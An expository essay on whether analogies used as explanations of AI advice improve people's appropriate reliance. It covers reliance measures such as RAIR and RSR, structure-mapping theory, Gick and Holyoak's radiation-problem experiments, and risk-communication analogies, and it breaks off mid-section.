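# Analogies as explanations of AI decisions, and their effect on over- and under-reliance

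## What appropriate reliance on AI advice is and how it is measured

AI systems now give advice on decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether to grant a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour. A person usually still makes the final decision, on the theory that a human can catch the system's mistakes. This requires appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. People often fail at both, and researchers have mostly tried to help them by explaining the system. One kind of explanation is the analogy, which compares something unfamiliar, such as how often the system is right or what it picked up on in an image, to something the person already knows. Experiments can test whether analogies improve reliance, but the answer depends on how the experimenters measure it.

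In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), participants decided whether to accept or reject a loan application. They saw twelve facts about the applicant, including income, credit history and the size of the loan, and made a decision before seeing an AI system's recommendation. Suppose a participant rejects the application and the AI then recommends accepting it. The screen looks the same whether the loan is sound or bad. If the loan is sound and the participant still rejects it, they have ignored correct advice, which is under-reliance. If the loan is bad and the participant switches to accepting it, they have given up a correct answer to follow wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

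Always following an AI system prevents under-reliance but causes over-reliance whenever the system is wrong, and always ignoring it does the reverse. A person can do better than both policies by judging case by case, but only if they can recognize at least some of the system's mistakes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which have a pattern that a human could spot, from random errors, which have none. If all the errors are random, the person should always follow the system when it is right more often than they are, and always ignore it when it is right less often.

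### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Researchers distinguish reliance from trust, although in everyday speech over- and under-reliance mean trusting the machine too much or too little. Lee and See (2004), writing about automation, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. The same customer could trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, which is why Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

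Experimenters measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by participants' decisions. To measure trust, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." Trust and reliance are loosely correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's recommendations at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. An explanation could therefore make people think better of a system without changing how they use it. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue on theoretical grounds for keeping the two measures separate. A high trust score also doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

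### The two-stage experiment

Reliance is also hard to infer from behaviour. If a participant accepts a loan that the AI system recommended, they may have followed the advice or already held that view, and researchers can't tell which from the final answer alone.

The usual solution is to ask participants twice, a design taken from older research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. Participants first answer a case without advice. They then see the same case with the AI's recommendation and any explanation being tested, and can keep or change their answer. A small bonus for each correct decision encourages them to answer carefully. The bonus was 10 pence in the loan experiments of He and colleagues and 12 cents in the experiment of Schemmer and colleagues.

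When a task has only two possible answers, the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person then relied on the system or on themselves. In the other four, the first answer and the advice disagree. If the person was wrong and the advice is correct, switching to the advice is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is under-reliance. If the person was right and the advice is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance.

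Schoeffer and colleagues point out two problems with the two-stage design. In many real settings, people don't form an independent answer before they see the advice, and people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. They re-analysed data from Tejeda and co-authors (2022), who had people classify everyday images with the AI's advice shown either from the start or only after they had answered. Participants who answered first followed the AI less often and were less accurate. The two-stage design therefore probably makes people seem less willing to follow advice than they would be at work, and some of the under-reliance in such experiments may come from the procedure.

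### The measures, with a worked example

He and colleagues measure reliance with two fractions. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. These fractions measure how much people rely on the system but not whether they were right to, so He and colleagues also measure accuracy under initial disagreement, the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct answer.

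Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means under-reliance and a low RSR means over-reliance.

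Suppose someone decides ten yes/no cases and the AI is right in seven. In those seven, the person's first answer is right three times and wrong four times. They keep the three right answers and correct two of the four wrong ones by switching, so RAIR is 2/4, or 0.5. In the three cases where the AI is wrong, the person's first answer is right twice. They keep one of those answers and abandon the other, so RSR is 1/2, or 0.5. In the remaining case, the person and the AI give the same wrong answer, and the person doesn't change it.

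| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 7 final answers match the AI's, out of 10 | 0.7 |
| Switch fraction | 3 switches, out of 6 initial disagreements | 0.5 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 3 correct final answers, out of 6 | 0.5 |
| RAIR | 2 switches, out of 4 cases with the person first wrong and the AI right | 0.5 |
| RSR | 1 answer kept, out of 2 cases with the person first right and the AI wrong | 0.5 |

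The person got five of the ten cases right alone and six with the AI's advice. Following the AI every time would have given seven. Switching to the AI's answer in all four cases where that helps, and in neither of the two where it hurts, would have given nine. In the remaining case, both answers were wrong. The reason to involve a person at all is the possible improvement from seven to nine, but this person would have done better to follow the AI every time.

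A RAIR and an RSR of 0.5 mean that the person switched to the AI's answer half the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and just as often when the AI was wrong and they were right, which is no better than deciding by chance. In a yes/no task, RAIR is the rate of switching to right advice and 1 − RSR is the rate of switching to wrong advice, so the difference between these rates shows how well the person can tell right advice from wrong. RSR alone can mislead, because someone who never changes their mind scores a perfect 1.

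Ten cases is also a very small sample. The RSR in the example is based on only two decisions, and it would have doubled if the person had rejected the AI's wrong advice once more. Experimenters get stable figures by averaging over many participants or by choosing cases where the AI is wrong more often than usual.

Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, finds three main views of what appropriate reliance is and only limited work on whether those views are valid across domains. RAIR and RSR belong to one of the three. Labels also differ, so switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Schemmer and colleagues themselves reserve "appropriate reliance" for the case in which the person with advice outperforms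 both the person alone and the AI alone. That is a much harder test than a rise in RAIR, and the person in the example does not pass it.

### More reliance can raise accuracy with no better judgement

The person in the example gained a correct answer, despite switching no more selectively than a coin flip would, because the AI was right in four of the six disagreements. Switching at random in half of them gains two correct answers and loses one. Switching in all six gains four and loses two, for a total of seven correct answers. Accuracy is then the highest so far, with a perfect RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, even though the person has stopped using any judgement.

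Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general version for yes/no decisions in which the person sees the advice from the start. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right and *A* the share that the person follows. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong follows both at the same rate. They are correct when they follow right advice and when they override wrong advice, so their expected accuracy is

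*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

If a system is right 70% of the time, expected accuracy is 30% plus 0.4 times the share of advice followed. A person who follows half of the advice can expect to be right half of the time, and one who follows 90% of it can expect to be right 66% of the time. Following all of it gives the system's own 70%, which is the most a person can expect if they can't tell when the advice is wrong. For any system better than chance, expected accuracy rises with the share of advice followed, so anything that gets people to follow more of it, including a confident tone, should make them more accurate on average.

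Someone who follows seven out of ten recommendations from the 70% system can end up anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven they follow. Choosing the seven blindly gives 58% on average. Judgement is what raises a person's accuracy above that average. The person in the worked example also agreed with the AI in seven cases out of ten and got 60% correct, about the same as blind choice.

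Equal gains in accuracy can therefore come from opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, and the advice they follow is all correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would rate the two explanations as equally good.

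Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to an experiment by Liu and co-authors (2021) with an AI system that was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations followed the AI in 85.9% of cases and got 61.5% right, slightly below the 62.5% or so that the formula for blind following gives. Participants who saw interactive explanations followed it slightly more and got 60.7% right.

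Conversely, luck can make people look better at judging AI advice than they are. A person with no ability to spot errors, who follows seven of ten recommendations from the 70% system, still has an 18.3% chance of beating the system on those ten cases. If a human and an AI together outperform the AI alone in a short experiment, that is weak evidence that the human contributed anything.

### How often explanations improve reliance

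Most explanations in this research highlight the words or image regions that counted most towards a prediction, a technique called feature importance. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier studies of explanations and appropriate reliance, which together made ten comparisons. Reliance improved in three comparisons, got worse in three and did not change in four. Five of the ten used feature importance for the individual case, and among these reliance improved in two, got worse in two and did not change in one.

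Schoeffer and colleagues report that a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations in most studies. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes the evidence on reliance as inconclusive. It notes that some explanations increase over-reliance, and that one study found this among people who said they knew the task well.

More recent experiments do find effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to take more good advice than feature-based explanations did (a higher RAIR), but also more bad advice than no explanation did (a lower RSR). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate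 parts. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better recognition of wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment is more hopeful, though perhaps not quite for the reason they give. In it, 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time overall. The researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that the system was right on exactly half of them, so following it more often could not by itself raise accuracy. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw the influential words highlighted. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = .05), while RSR did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). Trust scores barely differed, at 4.45 without highlighting and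 4.40 with it.

In the group without explanations, participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about 28% of the time and a wrong answer for correct advice about 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take this group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest that participants mostly kept their own answer whatever the advice was. With the highlighted words, the rates were further apart, at about 31% and 39%. Accuracy rose by 2.45 points between first and final answers in this group and fell by 1.56 points in the group without explanations, a significant difference. Judgement does seem somewhat better with the highlighted words, but this is one experiment with a borderline result on RAIR, and people with advice were not significantly more accurate than people alone.

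### The proposal to use analogies

*Walking on Eggshells*, a 2022 workshop paper by He and Gadiraju, suggests another approach: explaining the AI by analogy, so that people can use what they already know when they decide whether to rely on it. A year later, He and colleagues set out the reasoning more fully for a system's stated accuracy, the overall share of correct answers that users are told to expect. Users shown a high figure still follow the system less than the figure warrants. The researchers give the example of someone who takes the advice of a 95% accurate system only 80% of the time. By the formula above, such a person can expect to be right in 77% of cases if they cannot tell which advice is wrong, and in 85% at best. One possible cause of this under-reliance is that a bare percentage does not mean much to people. An analogy could give it meaning by mapping the unfamiliar quantity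 onto something with the same structure that the person knows well.

The proposal assumes that people will understand the analogy, that the analogy will help them understand the system, and that this understanding will lead them to rely on the system more appropriately. Each assumption could fail separately. The analogy may compare the system to something the person knows little about. The person may understand the analogy but draw the wrong conclusion about the AI from it. Or they may understand the system accurately but decide exactly as before, because they think they are better at the task than it is.

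The last link also has different requirements depending on what the analogy explains. Someone who understands that a system is right three times out of four knows how often it fails, but not whether it is failing now. That knowledge could overcome a general reluctance to follow good advice, and so raise the person's accuracy as far as the system's own, but it doesn't help them pick out the errors. An analogy for a single prediction might, if it shows them that the system's grounds in this case are poor. He, Gadiraju and their co-authors later tested both kinds of analogy, using loan applications for stated accuracy and images of skin lesions for individual predictions.

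## How people draw inferences from an analogy

An analogy can change how someone relies on an AI system only if they learn something about the system from the analogy. Since about 1980, psychologists have studied how people reach new conclusions about something unfamiliar (the target) by comparing it with something familiar (the source), and which facts about the source they apply to the target. Their examples come mostly from physics and puzzles, but their account also applies when someone compares an AI system to a weather forecast.

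### Structure-mapping theory

Gentner (1983) argues in *Structure-Mapping* that people do not judge an analogy by counting shared features. For example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, although they differ in size, shape, colour and substance. Pointing out that both tend to be cylindrical would not improve the analogy.

Gentner's theory describes what a person knows about a situation in terms of objects, attributes and relations. The sun and a planet are objects. An attribute belongs to a single object, as in YELLOW(sun), while a relation connects two or more things, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). That relation is first-order because it connects objects. A higher-order relation connects other relations, as cause does here:

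CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]

In words, the planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it.

Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The hearer pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, drops the attributes of the sun and planet, and tries to keep the relations between them. The hearer concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. If they also carry over the higher-order causal relation, they conclude that the electron revolves because the nucleus attracts it.

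*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes two rules for pairing things in the source with things in the target. One-to-one correspondence means that each thing in the source pairs with at most one thing in the target, so the sun cannot stand for both the nucleus and the electron. Parallel connectivity means that when two relations match, the things they connect must also match, in the same roles. If "the planet revolves around the sun" matches "the electron revolves around the nucleus", then the planet must pair with the electron and the sun with the nucleus.

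These rules still let in too much. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter, and the two statements have the same form, yet people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner's explanation is systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. Mass, attraction, distance and revolution all depend on one another through the laws of motion and gravity:

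*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *R*² = *m*₁ × *a*₁ = *m*₂ × *a*₂

Here *F* is the force between the sun and the planet, *G* is a constant, *R* is the distance between them, and *m* and *a* are the mass and acceleration of each. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. Equations of the same form hold for the atom, with electric charges replacing the masses in the formula for the force. The equations don't include temperature, so the hearer does not transfer it to the atom. Gentner does not assume that people know the equations, and thinks a vague sense that force, mass and motion are related is often enough.

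Systematicity also explains why people readily carry causes over from one side of an analogy to the other. Suppose someone hears that heat is like water, to explain how a warm house loses heat in winter. They may know that a vessel of water has a lid and that water flows out if the vessel has a hole. Because the hole causes the water to flow out, while the lid is an isolated fact, they are more likely to conclude that heat escapes through gaps in the house than to think about how the roof resembles a lid.

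An inference drawn from an analogy can be false. The solar system analogy supports the correct idea that the nucleus attracts electrons, but it equally supports the mistaken idea that electrons travel in neat orbits as planets do. Gentner treats drawing an inference and checking its plausibility as separate processes, because otherwise nobody could learn anything surprising from an analogy. A person who knows little about the target has little basis for checking the inference.

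There is fairly good evidence for the theory as an account of how people interpret analogies. Gentner reports that people wrote mostly about relations when they explained comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", but not when they described single objects. They also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most about relations. Falkenhainer and colleagues cite later experiments in which adults judged analogies to be sounder when the source and target shared a connected system. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) report that one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold across many kinds of mental tasks, and Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, argue that people use the same process for ordinary judgements of similarity. However, Gentner and her collaborators wrote all of these works, and interpreting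 a comparison is very different from deciding whether to take advice.

### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Falkenhainer and colleagues turned the theory into a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which shows where an inference comes from. In one example, they gave the program simple descriptions of two situations. In the source, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. The beaker is also wider than the vial. In the target, heat flows along a bar from coffee to an ice cube, and the coffee has the higher temperature. The target description leaves out what causes the flow. The program then goes through four steps.

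1. It finds local matches, which are pairs of items that might correspond. A relation can pair only with an identical relation, so "greater than" pairs with "greater than" and "flows" with "flows". Objects pair if they fill the same place in relations that match. This gives fourteen possible matches, and some of them conflict. Temperature could correspond to pressure or to diameter, because the beaker exceeds the vial in both.
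2. It merges these matches into the largest sets that obey one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity. Three rival interpretations result. One pairs pressure with temperature and the flow of water with the flow of heat, and another pairs diameter with temperature. The last pairs water with coffee, because both are liquids with a flat top. (The researchers used rules that allow matching attributes here, to show more of the process.)
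3. It looks for candidate inferences, which are facts in the source that connect to the matched parts but have no counterpart in the target. Only the interpretation based on pressure yields one. The source contains the fact that the difference in pressure causes the flow, so the program substitutes the matching terms and proposes that the difference in temperature causes the flow of heat.
4. It scores each interpretation. Each match passes 80% of its own score down to the matches between the things it connects, so a pair of objects scores highly if many matching relations involve it. The beaker and the coffee score 0.93 as a pair, while the pipe and the bar, which appear only in the flow, score 0.63. The totals for the three interpretations are 6.99 for pressure, 3.94 for diameter and 2.44 for the two liquids.

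The scores measure how well the structures fit, not whether the inferences are true. Falkenhainer and colleagues call every candidate inference a surmise that needs testing by other means. The third step matters most for explanations of AI, because the program can add to the target only if the source contains something that connects to the matches and is missing from the target description. Otherwise, even a perfect match produces no inferences.

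### The radiation problem

People can also use an analogy to work out what to do, which is closer to what a user of AI advice needs. The classic experiments use a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine at full strength only there. Few people think of this without help. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found the solution, both with prompting.

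In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a whole army would set off the explosives. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together. Gick and Holyoak then asked participants how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it, and told them to try to use the story as a hint. All ten people who read the story proposed aiming weak rays at the tumor from different directions, though three needed a further prompt. None of the ten people without a story proposed this solution.

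The result was much weaker when people weren't told that the story was relevant. Pedone and colleagues (2001) report that, across Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983, about 10% of people found the converging solution with no story, and about 30% found it after reading the fortress story without a hint. A hint to use the story raised the total to about 80%. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) therefore use solutions before the hint to measure whether people notice an analogy for themselves, and solutions after it to measure whether they can apply one. Most people could apply the story, but fewer than half of them noticed that it was relevant without a hint.

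One explanation for missed analogies is that people search their memories by surface similarity, and a fortress has little surface resemblance to a tumour. Gentner (1983) suggested that the comparisons that come to mind most easily are the least useful for finding general principles, because the two things share so much that it is hard to tell what matters. It is less clear how often people miss analogies outside the laboratory. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used analogous cues without a hint when they came across them after getting stuck on a problem. Gentner (2025) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy* that researchers have since disputed the claims that people often fail to retrieve analogous cases and that they retrieve mostly by surface features.

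An explanation of an AI system largely avoids this difficulty because it names the source. The reader is like someone who was given the hint, so the 80% figure is more relevant. But the fortress story contained a complete plan for a problem that people could not otherwise solve. A comparison with weather forecasts contains no such plan, and a user of AI advice already has a proposed answer and needs to decide whether it is right.

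In another story from Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The matching solution is to cut a path to the tumour, but under the terms of the problem an operation is impossible. Even with a hint, eight of the ten people who read the tunnel story proposed operating, compared with 43% of everyone else. The groups were small and the difference was only just significant, but it suggests that a close match can lead people to overlook a fact they have just read.

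In the other story, the general finds one road without mines. The matching solution is to send strong rays down an existing passage, such as the oesophagus. Seven of the ten people who read the story proposed this, but four of the seven needed prompting. One of them worked out that she had to "find the one route that would work" and then could not think of one. She had drawn the right inference from the analogy but could not apply it to the patient. A user of AI advice could fail in the same way if they learned from an analogy that the system performs poorly on unusual cases but could not tell which cases were unusual.

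### How meaning and purpose affect the mapping

The Structure-Mapping Engine pairs only identical relations, so it could not match capturing a fortress with destroying a tumour unless someone first described both as overcoming something. Gick and Holyoak thought that people redescribe the relations themselves, using what they know about the meanings of the words.

Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard built this idea into their multiconstraint theory, presented in *Analogical Mapping by Constraint Satisfaction* (1989). They agree with Gentner that people prefer consistent, one-to-one mappings, but add that people also prefer to pair things that have similar meanings and things that matter for their current purpose. Their program represents each possible pairing as a node in a network. Compatible pairings strengthen each other, rival pairings weaken each other, and pairings that are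 close in meaning or important to the goal get extra support. The network adjusts until it settles on a mapping. No preference is absolute, so a mapping can be slightly inconsistent if it pairs things with similar meanings and serves the purpose.

Holyoak and Thagard disagree with Gentner less than it may seem. She holds that two similar relations can be broken down into parts, some of which are identical. Falkenhainer and colleagues also accept that relevance to a person's purposes matters, but they think it does so later, when the person evaluates a finished mapping. Holyoak and Thagard think purpose shapes the mapping from the start. If they are right, someone deciding whether to follow an AI system will give most weight to whatever the analogy's source implies about following advice, even if the analogy was meant to explain something else.

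### Two AI explanations mapped by hand

An explanation could say that a loan system is 75% accurate, about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast. In this analogy, the system corresponds to the forecasting service, a recommendation to a forecast, and the outcome of the loan to the weather that follows. The table lists some beliefs a reader may have about forecasts and what each would imply about the system.

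| Belief about five-day forecasts | Implication for the loan system | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| They are right about three times in four | Its recommendations are right about three times in four | Yes, but the explanation already states this |
| They improve as the day approaches, because errors have less time to grow | Its recommendation will improve if the reader waits | No, unless new information comes in |
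| They are worse in unsettled weather | It is worse for some kinds of applicant | Perhaps, but the analogy does not identify them |
| They have let people down before, so people ignore them | The reader should ignore it | No, if it is right more often than the reader |

The explainer wants readers to carry over only the first belief, which is a single number. Readers have just seen that number for the system, so they don't need the analogy to infer it. In the terms of the Structure-Mapping Engine, the analogy produces a match but no useful candidate inference.

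The analogy may still help readers grasp the system's accuracy figure, a benefit that structure-mapping theory does not cover, but only if they know roughly how accurate forecasts are. A reader who thinks five-day forecasts are right half the time has two conflicting figures for the system and no obvious way to choose between them.

Systematicity favours connected knowledge, which in this source is in the other rows. A bare dislike of weather forecasts should not carry over, because it is an isolated attitude, but people who dislike forecasts usually have a reason. They remember a picnic that was rained on after a wrong forecast, and they have paid less attention to forecasts since. The same cause and effect fits an AI system that makes mistakes. Multiconstraint theory gives a further reason to expect readers to infer that they should pay less attention to the system, because whether to act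 on a forecast is the part of the source closest to their own decision. A reader who draws this inference will rely less on the system, although the analogy was meant to correct under-reliance.

Explanations of individual predictions have a different weakness. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, give the example of a biopsy in which an AI system has found a certain pattern of glands. The explanation states that the pattern is definitely a sign of prostate cancer, and compares this to recognising a unicorn by its horn. For a skin lesion, a similar explanation would be that this streak is a sign of malignancy as a beak is a sign of a bird. The whole mapping fits on one line:

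SIGN-OF(beak, bird) → SIGN-OF(streak, malignancy)

The analogy applies one relation to two pairs of objects. Because that relation isn't connected to any others, systematicity (the preference for mapping connected relations) can't guide further inferences, and the explanation already states the right-hand side of the analogy. The analogy does not explain why a streak should indicate cancer, what else could produce one, or how the system found it.

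A reader can still infer from the analogy how strong the sign is. He, Balayn and colleagues want a layperson to see that the pattern is strong evidence without having to learn what the glands are. But a beak is close to conclusive, because nearly every animal with a beak is a bird. Streaks are weaker evidence, because some harmless moles have them too. A reader who assumes a streak is as conclusive as a beak will be too confident in the system whenever its explanation includes one.

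Comparing a lesion's streaks to a bird's beak could also lead readers to more specific mistakes. Because every bird has a beak, they could conclude that a lesion without streaks must be harmless. They could also assume that streaks are as easy to recognise as beaks, when the system may have mistaken a hair or a shadow for a streak.

An explanation that compared the streak to smoke as a sign of fire would give the reader more to reason with. People know that fire causes smoke, that a barbecue also causes smoke, and that smoke is therefore a reason to go and look. These connected facts carry over fairly well to a streak that may come from a cancer or from a harmless mole. The reader would then have a reason to check the lesion for other signs before agreeing with the system. They would still need to know what to look for, something the participant with the unmined road did not know.

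### When an analogy should help, do nothing or mislead

If structure-mapping theory is right, an analogy should help when readers know the source well, the source contains a connected system of relations that also holds in the target, and they don't yet know that part of this system holds in the target. To help them rely on the AI appropriately, that new part also has to help them tell right advice from wrong.

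Suppose a system for skin lesions has learned mostly from pictures of pale skin, and the explanation compares it to someone who learned to drive in a country where it never snows. People know that practice makes a driver good in the conditions they practised in, and that this driver will make mistakes on icy roads. They can infer that the system will make more mistakes on dark skin. Since they can see the skin colour in each picture, they can follow the advice more readily for pale skin and question it more for dark skin.

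An analogy should have no effect when it only repeats what the explanation has already stated, when the reader understood the point without it, or when the reader does not know the source. In both of the AI explanations mapped above, the analogy mostly repeats the explanation. The later experiments with these two kinds of analogy found no improvement in appropriate reliance, as the theory would suggest. This is weak support for the theory, however, because the result would have been the same if people had learned a great deal from an analogy but not acted on it.

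An analogy that doesn't help people tell right advice from wrong can still change how often they follow the system. If the beak analogy makes every streak seem conclusive, people will switch to the AI's answer more often whether it is right or wrong, so RAIR will rise and RSR will fall. If the forecast analogy reminds people of a ruined picnic, they will switch less often in both cases. An experimenter who averaged over people who trust forecasts and people who don't might see no change, even though the analogy had affected nearly everyone.

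An analogy is most likely to mislead people when the source has a rich structure that the target lacks and they know too little about the target to notice. Most laypeople reading about an AI system are in this position. A richer source is not automatically safer, because the connected structure that makes an analogy informative also makes its mistakes more persuasive. Analogies may also make it harder to think of other ideas. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, three of the ten people without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue directly, and none of those who read about the divided army did. These numbers are too small to rely on, but one participant who had read that story said he liked his first solution so much that he found it hard to think of others.

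Giving people two sources might reduce the unwanted inferences. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing analogous examples the best-established way to get people to transfer relations to a new case. They attribute this to the comparison making the shared structure stand out, as Gick and Holyoak (1983) showed with pairs of stories in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*. An explanation of stated accuracy could compare the system to both the five-day forecast and a basketball player who makes three out of four free throws. Ruined picnics and forecasts that improve with time have no counterpart in basketball, so a reader who compares the two sources should give those details less weight. Both sources succeed about three times in four, which is what the explainer wanted to convey.

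## Analogies for numbers and risks outside AI

Comparing a loan system to the five-day weather forecast might give readers a better feel for what 75% accuracy means, even though it tells them nothing new about the system. He and colleagues had some reason to expect this, because earlier researchers had used familiar comparisons to explain medical risks and other hard-to-grasp numbers. Some of their experiments tested whether people could remember or estimate a number, some whether they could tell a large risk from a small one, and some how much at risk they felt. A comparison can change one of these without changing the others. For instance, it can make people feel safer without helping them tell a 1% risk from a much smaller one.

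### Remembering and estimating numbers

In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (2016), Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman added short clauses to numbers from news articles, comparing each number to something readers know. A clause might say, for example, that 695,000 square kilometres is about the size of Texas. People who read the clauses remembered the numbers better, made better estimates of numbers they had not read, and more often noticed when a number was wrong. In *To Put That in Perspective* (2018), Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein found benefits that lasted six weeks.

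This is encouraging, but it matters less for an AI system's stated accuracy. Users don't need to estimate the figure because it is on the screen, and 75% is not hard to remember.

Comparisons helped less with people's estimates of rare events. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), people estimated how likely various hazards were, some in the form "1 in x" and others in the form "x in 100,000". The form strongly affected the size of their estimates. Showing people the likelihoods of other risks reduced gross overestimates of rare events, but it did not reduce the effect of the form or make people's estimates agree better with their ratings on other scales.

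### Telling a large risk from a small one

People can understand a risk figure correctly and still react to it as they would to a different figure. In *Overcoming number numbness in prenatal risk communication*, Pighin, Bonnefon and Savadori asked 336 pregnant women how big they thought a 1 in X chance of a child having a certain condition was. Their answers depended on the condition's severity but not on X.

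Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2013), in *Using Comparison Scenarios to Improve Prenatal Risk Communication*, tested whether comparisons help people distinguish between levels of risk. Participants read about a woman whose prenatal test showed a risk of a chromosomal anomaly. Each participant saw one of three risks, for example 1 in 5390, 1 in 770 or 1 in 110, each seven times the one before. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the three levels when they saw the risk on its own, but did when they also read a scenario with two other numerical risks for comparison. In a second experiment, the researchers measured numeracy, a person's ease and skill with numbers, and found that the scenario helped only the more numerate participants.

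Keller and colleagues, whose experiment He and colleagues also cite, had more success with less numerate people. They studied radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. Radon is measured in picocuries per litre, a unit that means little to most people. A risk ladder shows radon levels as rungs from low to high, and some versions add the amount of smoking that carries the same risk. In a random sample of 257 people, the more numerate could use the ladder alone to distinguish low, medium and high risks, while the less numerate did this much less well. With the smoking comparison, both groups could generally distinguish them. This difference was only just statistically significant.

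The two studies used different kinds of comparison, which may explain why their results look contradictory. The prenatal scenario gave people two more numbers, which are of little use to someone who struggles with numbers. The risk ladder used heavy smoking, which most people know is dangerous without doing any arithmetic. The ladder still took some work to read. *Using a Familiar Risk Comparison Within a Risk Ladder* (Keller, 2011) tracked the eye movements of 68 people reading one and found that the less numerate looked at it for longer (a correlation of −.28 between numeracy and viewing time).

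An analogy may not be necessary. In another experiment in the study of pregnant women, with 461 participants, a brief comment that the risk was "above average" was enough to overcome the insensitivity to X. The equivalent for an AI system would be to tell users that it is right more often than most people.

### Feeling less at risk

Barilli and colleagues tested an analogy that doctors use for small probabilities, in which the patient imagines drawing a winning ball from a jar. According to He and colleagues, the analogy lowered the average rating of a 1 in 100 risk from 3.5 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale, and the rating of a 1 in 900 risk from 3.1 to 2.1.

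The gap between the two ratings was 0.4 points both with and without the analogy, so a ninefold difference in risk changed people's ratings less than half as much as the analogy did. The analogy also made winning a million-euro lottery seem less likely, so its effect was not simply to reassure people.

The lower ratings were an improvement only if people had been too worried to begin with, and we can't tell that from the ratings. Even the format of a number can shift them. *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier findings that a chance written as 1 in 200 seems larger than the same chance written as 5 in 1000.

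An analogy for an AI system's accuracy could likewise make every system seem more reliable, or less reliable, without helping users tell a 75% accurate system from a 95% accurate one. Users would then follow advice more often, or less often, regardless of how accurate the system was.

### Understanding what a medical claim leaves out

The best-known evidence in favour of analogies comes from Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2013), in *Transparent Communication of Health Risks*. They used analogies to explain a principle instead of the size of a number, and tested national samples of 517 Americans and 499 Germans. One question described an advertisement for an invented drug, Gritagrel, that cuts strokes by half. Participants chose which of six pieces of information would best show how much a person could benefit from it.

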